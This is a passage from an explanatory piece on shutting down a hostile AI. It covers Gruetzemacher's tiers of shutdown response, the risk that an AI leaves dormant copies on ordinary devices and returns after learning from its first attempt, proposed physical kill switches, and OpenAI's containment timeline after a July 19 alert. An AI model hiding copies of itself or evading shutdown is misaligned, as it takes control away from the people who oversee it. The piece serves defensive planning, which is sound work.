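The July attack was far from that point, because the two companies could end it themselves. In Gruetzemacher's lowest class of response, people disrupt nothing larger than a single data centre. In the next, they cut off networks or whole groups of data centres. In the highest, governments shut down power and production, which could harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of medicine, food and water. So the longer a hostile AI goes unnoticed, the more harm stopping it may cause, and the more certain leaders will want to be before they act.

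Containing the AI may not be enough either. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices and return when people restored their networks, having learned from its first attempt. People would have to remove those copies before lifting their emergency measures. If they couldn't be sure they had, they might have to replace the equipment or leave it disconnected indefinitely. They would face strong pressure to reconnect it, especially if the AI stayed quiet.

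Preparation could make stopping the AI possible, though still harmful, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, giving people physical controls that can rapidly shut down energy infrastructure and that no software can override. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown they expected people to survive.

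Exposure also has to come early enough for people to finish responding. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests, about four days to lock away the main model's family and ten days to find the version it had missed. Congress had still not passed the AI Kill Switch Act after four months. If an AI had needed another month to get beyond anyone's control, OpenAI's response might have been fast enough to stop it, but a new law would have come too late.
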